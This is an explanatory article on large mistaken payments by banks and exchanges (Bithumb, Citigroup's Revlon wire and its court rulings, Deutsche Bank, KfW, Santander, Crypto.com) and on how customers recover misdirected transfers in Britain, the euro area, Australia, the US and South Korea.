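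Citigroup lost nothing, even though it took hours to reverse its entry, much longer than Samsung Securities or Bithumb took to block sales. The two Korean firms had credited people who could see the new balance and sell it immediately.

### Why a 99.7% recovery rate says little about the loss

| Firm | Credited by mistake | Sold before the firm acted | Share deleted | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
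| Samsung Securities, 2018 | 2.8 billion shares | About 5 million shares | 99.8% | More than 9 billion won, before damages from employees |
| Bithumb, 2026 | 620,000 bitcoin | 1,788 bitcoin | 99.7% | 2.5 billion won in compensation, plus whatever it fails to collect of 644 million won |
| Citigroup, 2024 | $81 trillion | Nothing | 100% | None reported |
| Paxos, 2025 | $300 trillion in tokens | Nothing | 100% | None reported |

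Bithumb's 99.7% is the share of the credited coins that it deleted, and the number credited depended only on the typing error. If the error had created 6,200 bitcoin and customers had sold the same 1,788, Bithumb would have deleted only 71% of the credited coins, but it would have had the same number to replace.

The other 0.3%, the coins that customers sold, overstates Bithumb's loss, because Bithumb got most of the sale proceeds back. Those coins were worth 175 billion won at about 98 million won per bitcoin, the value Financial News used for the whole credit. Bithumb sued for 644 million won, less than 0.4% of that amount.

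Bithumb's full loss could still be much larger than the known costs. The sellers had pushed the price down, so the money Bithumb took back from them may not have been enough to buy the same number of coins. Bithumb would have lost about 1.75 billion won for every 1% that the replacement coins cost above what the sellers had received.

Recipients could never have turned most of the 60.76 trillion won into money. Selling 0.3% of the false coins pushed the price on Bithumb down by about 15%, and there would have been few buyers for the rest. Recipients also could not have withdrawn 620,000 bitcoin, because Bithumb had only about 46,000 real ones, nearly all of which belonged to other customers. The most Bithumb could have lost through withdrawals was those 46,000 bitcoin, worth about 4.5 trillion won.

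## Why did Citibank first lose and then win over its Revlon payment?

Citigroup could reverse its mistaken $81 trillion credit in 2024 because the money never left the bank. On 11 August 2020, however, its subsidiary Citibank mistakenly wired about $894 million of its own money to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Recipients returned about $385 million after Citibank asked for it, but ten firms that managed loans for other lenders kept about $500 million, and Citibank sued them.

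A trial judge ruled in February 2021 that the firms could keep the money, because Revlon owed their clients exactly that amount and the firms had no notice of a mistake. The Second Circuit appeals court disagreed in September 2022. It held that the firms had good reason to call Citibank and ask about the payment, and that Revlon did not have to repay the loan until 2023. *In re Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022), the appeals court's decision, also describes the error in detail.

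### How an interest payment became a repayment

In 2016 Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion for seven years from a large group of lenders. Citibank was the loan's administrative agent, which means it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. In August 2020 five of the lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for part of a newer one. Revlon had to pay those five the interest they had earned so far, and for convenience it decided to pay all the other lenders their interest too. It sent Citibank the total of $7.8 million.

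Citibank processed the payment in a program called Flexcube. The easiest and perhaps only way to do this was to record the whole loan as repaid and then set it up again without the five lenders' share. Recording a full repayment produced the interest payments Citibank wanted, but also $894 million in payments of principal, the sum originally lent. Staff had to send the principal to a wash account, an internal account for entries that involve no cash, because Flexcube wired payments out of the bank by default.

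To override the default, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, called FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. Citibank's manual listed all three, but the employee who set up the payment filled in only PRINCIPAL.

Three people had to approve the transaction. An employee of Wipro, an Indian contractor, entered it, a second Wipro employee checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. All three thought filling in PRINCIPAL was enough. "Looks good, please proceed," the manager wrote. "Principal is going to wash." Extra reviewers can catch a typing slip, but these reviewers shared the mistaken belief that caused the error.

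Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank. The employee had expected money to leave, because the lenders were supposed to get their interest. The warning did not give an amount, and the employee clicked "YES". Screenshots taken afterwards showed $894 million of principal under "Amount Paid", but the person who took them assumed it had gone to the wash account.

### The recall

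At about 9 the next morning, one of the Wipro employees comparing the previous day's incoming and outgoing payments found a huge gap. Staff first blamed the software. By early afternoon they had realised that they had left two fields unset, and at about 2:25 p.m., more than 20 hours after the payments, Citibank began sending recall notices.

Nineteen minutes earlier, a bank acting for many of the same lenders had sued Revlon and Citibank. In May 2020, Revlon had taken some of the collateral for the 2016 loan, including some of its best-known trademarks, and used it to back new loans. The bank alleged in its complaint that Revlon was insolvent by as much as $1.71 billion.

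The lenders had a strong motive to keep Citibank's money because the 2016 loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. A lender that was owed $10 million had received the full amount for a claim worth $2 million to $3 million on the market. Managers acting for about 200 lenders still returned their payments, but ten managers, acting for 126 lenders, refused.

Six of the ten firms learned about the principal only when Citibank asked for it back. The other four had noticed it earlier. An employee at Allstate's investment arm asked colleagues that morning, "Could this be a mistake?" The employee later testified that they were asking whether the report of the payment was accurate. None of the ten called Citibank or Revlon to ask.

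### Restitution and the Banque Worms exception

New York law generally requires people to return money they receive by mistake if they had no right to it, "however negligent the party paying may have been", as a New York court put it in 1873. In Japan, by contrast, Mizuho's carelessness reduced its damages. In New York, a recipient can usually keep the money only if it has changed its position so much because of the payment that repaying it would be unjust.

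Creditors have another defence, called discharge for value, which sometimes lets them keep a mistaken payment of a debt without showing any change of position. Bithumb had owed its customers almost nothing, so they could not have argued this when it sued them for restitution, but the Revlon lenders could.

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, adopted the rule in 1991 in *Banque Worms*. A company named Spedley owed money to Banque Worms, which had asked for repayment. Spedley told its bank, Security Pacific, to pay, then told it to pay someone else instead. Security Pacific mistakenly sent nearly $2 million to Banque Worms. The court let Banque Worms keep the money, partly because businesses need to be able to treat wire transfers as final. It said that a recipient that is entitled to the money and does not know of a mistake "should not have to wonder whether it may retain the funds".

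### The trial court's decision

Judge Jesse Furman of the federal trial court in New York heard the Revlon case by video in December 2020. He ruled for the ten firms on 16 February 2021, a date given in Choate's *Federal Appeals Court Rules Citibank Entitled to Recover $500M Erroneous Payment*. He went through the elements of the defence:

- **The recipients must be creditors.** Revlon owed each lender the exact amount that Citibank had sent. Citibank objected that the loan was not due for another three years. Furman replied that the rule, as an influential legal reference work stated it in 1937, did not require the debt to be due.
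- **The payment must discharge the debt.** Citibank argued that none of the firms had credited Revlon with a repayment in their books. Furman rejected this argument too.
- **The recipients must not have caused the mistake by misrepresentation.** Neither the lenders nor their managers had done so.
- **They must not have had notice of the mistake.** Furman found that the firms believed the payment was intentional, and that this was reasonable.

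On the last point, the amounts persuaded him most, since they matched to the penny what Revlon owed. He thought it unlikely that one of the world's most sophisticated banks had made a mistake of nearly $1 billion "that had never happened before".

Both arguments have weaknesses. An exact match would be strong evidence against a typing error, but it does not rule out other mistakes. Citibank's staff had set Flexcube to record a full repayment, so the program calculated the exact debt, though the lenders could not have known this. Enormous mistaken payments were also not unheard of. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), an article by someone who worked on a brief in the appeal, counts five publicly reported since 2014, each for hundreds of millions of dollars.

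### What the lenders should have asked

The appeals court ruled for Citibank on two grounds. The first was that the firms had notice of the mistake under New York law. The state's "inquiry notice" standard treats people who have good reason to ask a question, but do not ask it, as if they knew the answer.

The appeals court asked whether a prudent investor with the firms' information would have checked the payment. The firms had wanted it to ask whether they should have known of the mistake. Under the court's test, a mistake had to be more than possible, but it did not have to be more likely than not. A firm could therefore reasonably believe that the payment was genuine and still have notice that it might be a mistake.

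Real lenders had nothing to gain from checking, because asking could not make the payment genuine. The court therefore imagined an investor who would lose money if the payment turned out to be a mistake, and could avoid the loss by finding out in time. It concluded that four warning signs would have led such an investor to call Citibank:

- **Nobody had announced a repayment.** Revlon had to give Citibank three business days' notice before repaying early, and Citibank had to tell the lenders "promptly". Furman thought this might allow Citibank to tell them after the payment. The appeals court replied that the notice would then be useless, because its purpose was to let lenders plan how to reinvest the money.
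- **Revlon did not seem able to pay.** Furman noted that it had raised money in May and that its main owner, the billionaire Ronald Perelman, had a reputation for rescuing it. The appeals court thought the May borrowing made another one less likely, because Revlon had already used so much of its collateral.
- **Repaying in full seemed wasteful.** Revlon could have bought parts of the loan on the market at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, at least until its purchases pushed up the price.
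- **Revlon had just tried to avoid repaying early.** Four days before the payment, it had offered to exchange some notes due in 2021 for notes due in 2024. If too many of the old notes had remained, the 2016 loan could have fallen due in November 2020. The offer made no sense if Revlon was about to repay the loan anyway.

Some facts suggested the payment was genuine. Citibank's statements to the lenders described the interest as "due", which was true only if Revlon was repaying principal. Revlon also had a reason to get rid of lenders who were about to sue it. The appeals court accepted this evidence but did not think it explained away the warning signs.

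Furman had also found that, even if the firms had a duty to check, four of them had done enough by confirming that several clients had received exactly what Revlon owed them. The appeals court said the matching amounts could not explain why an insolvent company was repaying a loan three years early. One telephone call to Citibank, the lenders' own agent, would have settled the question.

The firms objected that such a duty undermines the finality that *Banque Worms* was meant to protect. Lenders do now have to wonder whether some payments are mistakes. But *Banque Worms* protected only recipients without notice, and in this case the lenders needed only to call a bank they already dealt with.

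### A debt that was not yet due

The appeals court's second ground was that Revlon's lenders were not yet entitled to repayment. *Banque Worms* protected a recipient that was "entitled" to the money, and in the court's view a lender is entitled to repayment only once it can demand it. Banque Worms could demand its money, but Revlon's lenders could not do so until September 2023 unless something made the loan fall due early.

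Furman had relied on cases in which courts did not mention this requirement. The appeals court pointed out that the leading ones were from outside New York and that none appeared to involve a debt not yet due.

The appeals court also thought its reading made the discharge-for-value rule fairer. The rule was meant to decide who should bear a loss when neither side deserved it more. A lender that has to return an early repayment still has the loan it agreed to make, but if it keeps the money, it gets far more than it bargained for. At market prices, the ten firms' clients had received about $500 million for claims worth $100 million to $150 million.

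### Where the judges differed

All three appeals judges agreed that Citibank should win. Pierre Leval wrote the main opinion, and Robert Sack joined it. The third judge, Michael Park, thought that opinion was overcomplicated, according to the LSTA, the US loan market's trade association. He called the case "straightforward" (Mayer Brown, *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight*, 2022). In a separate opinion in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020*, Park (2022) described discharge for value as a narrow exception for creditors who were owed the money. Since nobody owed the lenders this money yet, he saw no need to examine the warning signs.

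Leval did not find the case straightforward, and he added a third possible ground in a note of his own. He doubted that the defence covered purely accidental payments. Security Pacific had meant to pay Spedley's debt and was wrong only about what its customer wanted. Citibank knew its duties and had never meant to pay Revlon's debt. Its only mistake was about how to fill in a form in Flexcube.

If other courts adopted this view, a bank could recover money it sent because of a software or data-entry error, even from a creditor whose debt was due. For now, it is one judge's opinion on a point the parties had not argued, and Sack did not sign it.

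### Two years without the money

When Citibank won, it could recover the money from the firms because they still held it. Soon after Citibank sued in August 2020, Furman barred the firms from moving the funds, and they agreed to extend the freeze until the end of the trial. If they had passed the money on to their clients, Citibank might have had to pursue the clients and perhaps the clients' own investors.

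The money stayed frozen after Citibank lost. In May 2021 Furman kept the freeze in place on condition that Citibank asked the appeals court within seven days to extend it, according to an order quoted by Inner City Press (2021). When the appeals court ruled on 8 September 2022, it returned the case to Furman and kept the money frozen until a final ruling.

Citibank had by then been without about $500 million for almost 25 months. The trial court took six of those months. The appeal took most of the rest, including nearly a year between the hearing and the decision, a delay for which Leval apologised. Besides legal fees, the wait cost Citibank roughly $10 million for each percentage point of annual interest it could have earned on the money. Even at several percentage points, the lost interest would be small compared with the $500 million.

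Revlon had also filed for bankruptcy in June 2022, so returning the money left the lenders with claims on a bankrupt company.

### If the loan had already been due

Citibank might well have lost if it had made the same mistake a few months later. The loan could have fallen due on 16 November 2020 if Revlon had not dealt with its 2021 notes in time, and the lenders would then have been entitled to the money. That would have removed the second of the court's two grounds for ruling in Citibank's favour, which was the only one Park relied on.

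The first ground would also have been much weaker. Only early repayments had to be announced. Revlon would no longer have had a reason to avoid an early due date, and buying the loan cheaply would have been harder once lenders could demand payment in full. A payment of exactly the right amount would have looked less strange.

Two warning signs would have remained, since the lenders believed that Revlon could not pay and Citibank's statements mentioned only interest. The appeals court relied on the warning signs together and did not say whether any one of them would have been enough. A prudent investor might still have called Citibank, but the case would have been far more like *Banque Worms*, in which the bank that made the mistake lost.

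The ten firms' clients could then have kept about $500 million. If Citibank had been able to take over their claims on Revlon, and the claims were still worth 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, its net loss would have been $350 million to $400 million, before interest and legal fees.

### Erroneous-payment clauses and later cases

Furman's ruling had a major impact on lending, according to *Down to the Wire*, a note on the case by the law firm Seward & Kissel. Before the appeal was decided, banks that act as agents began adding erroneous-payment clauses to loan agreements, under which a lender promises to return a mistaken payment when the agent asks.

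In a typical clause, the lender also gives up the discharge-for-value defence. It agrees that if a payment's amount or date differs from the agent's notice, or if no notice came, it will treat the payment as a possible mistake and tell the agent. Some clauses let the agent take over the lender's part of the loan if the agent does not get the money back.

Such a clause would probably have spared Citibank the lawsuit. Citibank's statements listed only interest, so any lender that also received principal would have had to report the difference and return the money on request. It would not have mattered whether the loan was due or whether an investor would have been suspicious. But a clause cannot help recover a payment to someone who never signed the agreement, and an agent may still have to sue a lender that breaks its promise.

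Without such a clause, the appeals court's ruling leaves creditors a narrow defence. Seward & Kissel note that it requires the debt to be payable and the recipient not to have inquiry notice of a mistake. The ruling may also matter outside the loan market. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Second Circuit Definitively Defines 'Inquiry Notice' Under New York Law* predicts that it will guide bankruptcy courts, which also have to decide what a creditor should have known.

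New York's own courts could still disagree, because a federal court's reading of state law does not bind them. Leval and Sack had first planned to refer the case to the state's Court of Appeals, and Leval had drafted an opinion doing so. They dropped the plan mainly because it would have added at least another year and they had become more confident that New York law favoured Citibank.

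## How often do banks recover other large payments sent by mistake?

Citibank's two-year fight over the Revlon payment was unusual. In the other large cases that became public, recipients that were solvent financial institutions returned the whole sum quickly and without a lawsuit. Banks have had more trouble when the recipient was failing, when there were thousands of recipients, or when the recipient was an individual who had spent the money.

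| Error | Amount | Time to discovery | Means of recovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank to a hedge fund, 2015 | $6 billion | Within a day | Return by the client | All recovered |
| Deutsche Bank to its own account at Eurex, 2018 | €28 billion | Minutes | Cancellation | All recovered |
| KfW to four banks, 2017 | €7.6 billion | Soon afterwards | Recall | All recovered, at a cost of €25,000 |
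| KfW to Lehman Brothers, 2008 | About €320 million | Within a day | Claim in the bankruptcy | Final recovery unclear |
| Santander UK to many recipients, 2021 | £130 million | Soon afterwards | Requests to other banks | Final recovery unclear |
| Commercial Bank of Ethiopia to its customers, 2024 | About $14 million | Hours | Public pressure and threats of prosecution | More than three quarters recovered within two weeks |
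| Crypto.com to one recipient, 2021 | A$10.5 million | Seven months | Lawsuit and sale of property | Final recovery unclear |
| A Nigerian bank to one customer, reported in 2026 | About €1 million | Not reported | Seizure by the authorities | Most recovered |

### A hedge fund and a clearing house

In June 2015 a junior employee in Deutsche Bank's foreign-exchange sales team sent $6 billion to a US hedge fund. The employee had processed a gross figure instead of a net one, according to Fortune (2015). Firms that trade with each other often owe money in both directions and pay only the difference. For example, if a bank owes a fund $6 billion and the fund owes the bank $5.95 billion, the bank should pay $50 million.

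Deutsche Bank got the money back the next day and reported the error to regulators in Britain, the euro area and the United States, according to The Independent. The employee's boss had been on holiday. The bank's "four eyes principle" required a second person to review every trade. The Global Treasurer's *Hedge fund gets an accidental $6 billion from Deutsche Bank* (2015) cites the *Financial Times* on why the review did not catch the mistake.

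Neither side explained publicly why the fund returned the money so promptly, but it had little to gain from refusing. It was a client of the bank, and nothing suggests that it could claim the $6 billion as repayment of a debt, as the Revlon lenders did. By refusing, it would have lost a trading partner and probably faced a lawsuit. At an annual interest rate of 1%, going without $6 billion for a day costs a bank only about $167,000.

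Deutsche Bank's next large error was almost six times as big and even easier to undo. On 16 March 2018 it sent €28 billion to Eurex, Deutsche Börse's derivatives exchange, when it had meant to send far less. Fortune (2018) reported that the payment was part of a daily collateral adjustment. Eurex's clearing house holds collateral from banks in case they cannot meet their obligations, and the amount each bank must post changes as prices move.

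Deutsche Bank sent the money to its own account at Eurex, so no client had to agree to return it. The bank cancelled the transfer within minutes, according to DW's *Deutsche admits huge unintended transfer* (2018). As with Citigroup's $81 trillion credit, the money never reached anyone who could spend it.

*Oops...Deutsche Bank makes 28bn euro transfer in error* (2018) notes that the €28 billion was more than Deutsche Bank's market value. That comparison overstates the danger, because a clearing house would have had no reason to keep the money. The European Central Bank was still concerned enough to send a questionnaire about the bank's internal controls, according to Reuters' *ECB asks Deutsche Bank to clarify mistaken $34 billion transfer* (2018). A control that lets €28 billion through to a safe account might also let a large payment through to a riskier one.

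### KfW's payments to Lehman and to four other banks

The German state-owned development bank KfW mistakenly sent money to a failing bank in one of its two best-known payment errors, and to banks that could repay in the other. On 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, KfW sent it about €320 million. Reports of the amount ranged from €300 million to €350 million, partly because the euro-dollar exchange rate changed.

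The payment was part of a swap, a contract in which two parties exchange payments. Banks often program such payments in advance so that computers send them automatically, according to Expatica's *A 300 million euro snafu*. KfW had not updated a check on Lehman that would have stopped the payment, according to FinTech Futures' *Germany’s KfW Bank in €5bn money transfer error*. DW's *Banking Blunder* (2008) noted that Lehman's troubles had been the world's top news story the day before.

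The payment that KfW called a mistake may have been a bad decision. A German newspaper reported that KfW's managers had seen Lehman's collapse coming over the weekend and had found no compelling reason to stop the transfer, according to The Local's *KfW transfer to Lehman reportedly no mistake* (2008). Frankfurt prosecutors searched the bank that October as they investigated whether those responsible had broken their duty to protect its assets by failing to block the payment, according to Reuters' *GERMANY*. KfW suspended two members of its executive board and later dismissed them.

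KfW could not simply recall the money, because a bankrupt company generally cannot pay one creditor in full ahead of the others. Creditors instead file claims and wait for a share of whatever is left. KfW also had a weaker argument than a bank that pays the wrong company, because it had apparently owed Lehman this payment under the swap, even though Lehman would not make the payment due in return.

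A week after the bankruptcy, The Local's report suggested that KfW would get only about half of the money back, which would have meant a loss of about €160 million. In December 2009 a news report citing an unnamed source said that KfW would recover some of the money, but the final amount remains unclear.

Other creditors' results are a poor guide to KfW's, because Lehman consisted of many companies with separate bankruptcies. S&P Global Ratings' *Bulletin* (2008) identified the US parent, Lehman Brothers Holdings, as KfW's debtor. Lehman's London company had paid its ordinary creditors 100% of their claims by April 2014, according to the law firm Allen & Overy. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, recovered its whole claim of about €8.5 billion on Lehman's German subsidiary, plus interest and legal costs. It held collateral for all but about €1.9 billion of the claim, but still waited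 six and a half years for the last payment.

KfW's later error was much larger but cost almost nothing. On 20 February 2017, an experienced programmer entered a wrong setting that made the bank's software send repeated payments to four other banks, according to DW's *Germany's 'dumbest bank' makes new payment blunder* (2017). Early reports put the total at €5 billion to €6 billion. A member of KfW's executive board later said the total was €7.6 billion and that the bank had recovered all of it at a cost of €25,000, according to TVC News.

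KfW said it had noticed the error immediately, but according to a Bloomberg report cited by FinTech Futures, the Bundesbank had to tell KfW that it had overdrawn its account there. A bank that sends out billions too much may run short of money in its central-bank account, so someone outside the bank can notice the error even if its own staff do not. A misdirected payment of the usual size does not cause a shortfall that outsiders would notice.

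The 2017 error was about 24 times as large as the payment to Lehman. If KfW did lose half of the Lehman payment, that error cost it 6,400 times as much as the 2017 one. The recipients' solvency explains much of this difference, but the payments also differed legally, because KfW had apparently owed Lehman the money it sent, while the four banks had no claim to the extra money.

### Thousands of recipients

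On Christmas Day 2021, Santander UK made about 75,000 payments twice. The original payments came from about 2,000 business customers and included wages and supplier bills. The duplicates totalled £130 million and came from Santander's own money, so the customers lost nothing. The bank blamed a scheduling fault and said it had identified the problem quickly.

The average duplicate was only about £1,700. Deutsche Bank could recover $6 billion from a single client, but Santander had tens of thousands of payments to recover, many from accounts at other banks. It asked those banks to help, but some were reportedly reluctant to take money back from customers who had already spent it, because this could push those customers into overdraft.

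Santander does not appear to have published how much it recovered. It had a strong legal claim to each duplicate, but suing over £1,700 could easily cost more than that. A bank that makes many small mistaken payments therefore depends on recipients who still have the money and on other banks willing to help.

The Commercial Bank of Ethiopia, the country's largest, had an easier task in one respect, because its own customers had taken the money. In March 2024 a system fault let them withdraw or transfer more than they had in their accounts. Word spread among university students, who queued at cash machines, and the bank took several hours to stop the transactions.

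Early reports said that customers had taken more than $40 million, but the bank later put the amount at about 801 million birr, or $14 million. It promised not to seek charges against people who returned the money and displayed the names and photographs of some who did not. Within two weeks it had recovered more than three quarters of the total.

Publishing customers' photographs is harsh, and banks in many countries could not do it lawfully. It also requires knowing who has the money. The bank that did this had its customers' names and account records, and many of the students were at universities that could pass on its demands. Santander could not put the same pressure on another bank's customers, and most of them had done nothing to cause the error.

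### One person who spends the money

In May 2021 the cryptocurrency platform Crypto.com meant to refund A$100 to a customer in Melbourne. An employee typed an account number into the amount field, and the company sent about A$10.5 million to a bank account. Nobody at Crypto.com noticed until an audit in December.

By the time a court froze the account in February 2022, most of the money was no longer in it. The recipients had spent A$1.35 million on a house, which the Supreme Court of Victoria ordered sold to repay Crypto.com. One of them later pleaded guilty to dealing with the proceeds of crime. It is unclear how much the company eventually recovered.

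The delay caused much of the loss. On the first day, the company could have asked one bank to freeze one account, but seven months later it had to trace the money through other accounts and the recipients' purchases. A house, for example, may sell for less than they paid. Individuals who have spent several million dollars also rarely have enough other money to repay it, so a court judgment may recover little.

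A Nigerian bank mistakenly credited about €1 million to a customer because of a technical fault, according to the Turkish news site Son Dakika (2026). The customer refused to return the money and reportedly chose a year in prison when a court offered that as the alternative to repayment. But the authorities froze the accounts that had received the money and seized most of it. This account is second-hand and may simplify what the court ordered.

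If the story is accurate, freezing the money helped the bank more than the threat of prison did. A customer may be willing to spend a year in prison to keep €1 million, but freezing the money removes that option.

### Solvency, relationship and number

A bank's chances of recovering a mistaken payment depend first on whether the recipient can repay it. A hedge fund that has had $6 billion for a day still has it, while a bankrupt bank or a person who has spent the money may not. Speed matters partly because a recipient can lose the ability to repay. KfW needed to stop its payment before Lehman filed for bankruptcy, and Crypto.com needed to act before the recipients spent the money.

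A solvent recipient that regularly does business with the sender has a reason to repay without being sued. Banks pay one another every day, and a bank that keeps a duplicate payment can expect other banks to do the same when it makes a mistake. Someone who receives a stranger's money has no such relationship to protect.

This explanation does not fully account for the Revlon case. The ten firms that refused to return the money were solvent and dealt with Citibank regularly, but they had a plausible legal defence and their clients stood to gain hundreds of millions of dollars. A bank's relationship with the recipient helps most when the recipient has no arguable right to the money.

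Asking for money back takes more work when there are more recipients. One employee can arrange the return of $6 billion by telephoning another firm's treasury, but 75,000 payments require a system for sending requests, answering complaints and deciding which claims to abandon. However, with more recipients, a single refusal puts only a small part of the money at risk.

These explanations fit the known cases, but there are too few cases to measure how much each explanation matters. The payments to solvent institutions were also the ones that banks discovered fastest, and their recipients had the weakest claims to keep the money. If a hedge fund had received $6 billion and the bank had taken seven months to notice, the money might have been much harder to recover.

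### What banks' loss statistics leave out

Banks keep records of operational losses, which come from failures of staff, systems and procedures or from outside events such as fraud. Regulators use these records to decide how much capital a bank needs. Mistaken payments belong to a category called execution, delivery and process management, which also includes missed deadlines, faulty documents and disputes with suppliers.

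The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, collected data from 121 banks in 17 countries for its 2008 loss survey. This category made up about 31% of losses of at least €20,000, and 25% of their total value. In an earlier survey of 2001 losses of at least €10,000 at 89 banks, the shares were about 35% and 29%.

Processing failures are therefore common, but they are not usually the most expensive kind. In the 2008 survey, the average loss from a processing failure was about four fifths of the average for all operational losses. Losses from the way banks treated clients or designed products made up 18% of operational losses by number but 52% by value. But these surveys are old, and banks have automated much more of their work since then.

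ORX, an association through which financial firms share anonymous data on operational losses, also uses a threshold of €20,000. Both its threshold and the Basel Committee's apply to the loss, not the amount a bank sent by mistake, and a payment that comes back quickly may cause no loss.

Under European Union reporting rules, a bank that recovers money within five working days counts as a loss only the part it did not recover in that time. Deutsche Bank's $6 billion payment would therefore produce no reportable loss, apart from any other costs. KfW's €7.6 billion error might appear as a loss of €25,000, just above the usual threshold.

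The loss data therefore can't be used to calculate a recovery rate for mistaken payments. Suppose a bank mistakenly makes 100 payments of €1 million each. It gets 97 of them back the next day and later recovers €400,000 of the remaining €3 million. The loss data would show three losses and a recovery rate of 13%, although the bank had recovered 97.4% of the money.

A near miss is an error that could have caused a large loss but did not. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no comprehensive figures for the industry, according to the *Financial Times*. The newspaper reported in 2025 that Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before, according to an internal report. In these cases, the bank processed the wrong amount but eventually recovered the money.

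Citigroup alone had 23 such errors in two years, while only three of the payments in the table above were that large. If other big banks have a similar record, the public doesn't hear about most billion-dollar mistakes. Citigroup's count does not provide a recovery rate either, because it includes only errors that the bank undid. To calculate a rate, banks would have to publish the amounts they sent by mistake, including those they got back within a day.

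## Can a customer recover a misdirected bank payment, and do name checks help?

Unlike a bank that pays another bank by mistake, a customer who mistypes an account number often doesn't know who received the money, and needs two banks to find the recipient and ask for it back. The outcome depends heavily on the rules for recipients who don't reply. In Britain and Australia, the customer usually gets the money back if the recipient doesn't reply, but in the euro area the request fails.

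Many banks now compare the payee's name with the name on the account before sending a payment. These checks probably prevent many payments to wrong accounts, though the main figures come from the organisation that runs the British check. Name checks cannot catch a wrong amount or a duplicate payment.

### Mistakes and scams

A misdirected payment goes to an account the payer did not mean to pay. In a scam, a fraudster tricks the payer into sending the money. Banks usually handle the two separately. Britain's recovery process for mistakes excludes any payment that raises a suspicion of fraud, according to *Credit payment recovery*, a guide from the British bank Griffin. Australia's process also excludes scams. The country's financial regulator, ASIC, said scammers empty the receiving account too quickly for the process to work, according to Information Age's *Updated ePayments Code addresses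 digital payments*.

### Britain: up to 20 working days

British banks call their process for recovering misdirected payments credit payment recovery. In *I've paid the wrong account*, Nationwide first suggests that customers contact the recipient directly if they can. Otherwise, Nationwide contacts the recipient's bank within two working days, and that bank has another 18 working days to respond. MoneyHelper's public guide *How to sort a problem with a payment* gives the same total of 20 working days.

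If the mistake is clear and the recipient doesn't dispute the claim within 15 working days, the bank returns the money, according to Griffin. If the circumstances are less clear, the bank returns the money only if the recipient consents, according to Finextra's *UK consumers to get redress for mobile and online payments*.

Banks don't normally use the process for a single payment under £25. It also excludes card payments, payments in other currencies and trade disputes, so a customer unhappy with a purchase cannot use it to get a refund.

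### The euro area: no reply means no refund

The European Payments Council, an industry body, writes the rules for bank transfers in euros. Its *Clarification Paper on SCT and SCT Inst Scheme Rulebooks* (2025) explains that the word "recall" applies only to duplicates, technical faults and fraud. The payer's bank has 10 business days to recall a duplicate or a payment caused by a technical fault, and 13 months to recall a fraudulent one. The recipient's bank can then return the money itself if the law or its agreement with the recipient allows this.

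A customer who entered the wrong account number or the wrong amount must use a weaker procedure, called a request for recall by the originator. The customer has 13 months to ask, but only the recipient can agree to return the money. The recipient's bank must answer within 15 business days. If the recipient hasn't replied by then, the bank must refuse the request and give "No response from the Beneficiary" as the reason.

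Even a successful request may not bring back the full amount, because the recipient's bank may charge a fee, which can include any loss from converting the euros into another currency and back. The European Payments Council thinks neither the recipient nor the recipient's bank should pay for someone else's mistake. Its *Guidance On Reason Codes For SCT R-transactions* (2024) advises payers who entered a wrong account number to be more careful next time.

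### Australia: the recipient has to object

Until ASIC revised its code of practice in 2011, Australian banks could not take back a mistaken payment without the recipient's consent. This was true even if the bank was sure of the mistake and the money was still in the account, according to ASIC's *Regulation Impact Statement* (2011). The current rules, in ASIC's *ePayments Code* (2022), favour customers who report a mistake quickly. If the money is still there and the recipient's bank agrees that the payment was a mistake, it must do the following:

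| When the customer reports the mistake | What the recipient's bank must do |
|---|---|
| Within 10 business days | Return the money without needing consent |
| After that, but within seven months | Freeze the money for 10 business days, then return it unless the recipient shows a right to it |
| After seven months | Ask for the recipient's consent |

The customer's bank has up to five business days to send the request. If the customer reported the mistake within 10 business days, the recipient's bank then has up to 10 more to return the money, for a total of 15. If the customer reported it later, the recipient's bank has up to 10 business days to investigate, 10 to hold the frozen money and two to return it, so the process can take 27. The Code requires the freeze only after the investigation, so the recipient may spend the money before then.

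ASIC's *Review of the ePayments Code* (2021) explains that the extra steps protect recipients, because returning money becomes more burdensome over time. Someone who received an unexpected A$500 in March may have spent it by October without noticing.

The Code does not protect everyone. It was still voluntary in 2022, when the government was considering making it mandatory, according to ASIC (2022). AFCA, Australia's financial ombudsman, says it also does not cover internet payments by small businesses.

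### The United States: the bank may agree

In the United States, a customer who sends a wire transfer to the wrong person depends more on the recipient's bank. New York's commercial code lets that bank cancel the payment but does not require it to. Other US payments, such as the batch transfers used for wages and bills, have their own rules.

### When the recipient refuses or has spent the money

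In Australia, as in New York, a payer can usually demand a mistaken payment back even if the error was careless. But this right is hard to use, because the payer may first have to go to court to learn who received the money. ASIC noted that this would often cost more than the payment was worth.

In Australia, the payer may also have a claim against the recipient's bank, unless that bank passed on the money without notice of a mistake. Some in the industry argued that a mismatch between the name and account number did not give a bank such notice, because industry procedures let banks process payments by number alone. ASIC replied that these procedures were not law and could not remove a bank's liability to the payer.

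In Britain, a bank that cannot recover the money must explain the customer's other options, which may include complaining or suing the recipient, according to Which?'s *How do I get my money back*. The customer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman, but only about how the bank handled the case. According to MoneySavingExpert's *Sent money to the wrong bank account?* (2016), anyone who spends money that isn't theirs commits a crime, although a conviction would normally require proof of dishonesty.

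Under Australia's Code, the recipient's bank can pursue all, part or none of the money that the recipient has already spent. It may consider whether repayment would cause hardship or overdraw the account, and how likely it is to recover the money, but ASIC expects it to start from the view that recipients aren't entitled to other people's money. For example, if a customer sends A$3,000 to the wrong account and the recipient has only A$1,200 left, the bank could return the A$1,200 and arrange for the recipient to repay the other A$1,800 in instalments.

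The customer's bank must report the outcome in writing within 30 business days. A dissatisfied customer can complain to that bank and then to AFCA. The Code does not make either bank liable for a mistaken payment, but AFCA can award compensation where it considers this fair.

### South Korea's recovery figures

South Korea publishes unusually clear figures on recovery. Since July 2021, the Korea Deposit Insurance Corporation (KDIC), a public agency, has helped people whose own bank has already asked the recipient to return the money and failed (Park, *Applications for Erroneous Remittance Refund Support Available from the 6th Through Forecast*).

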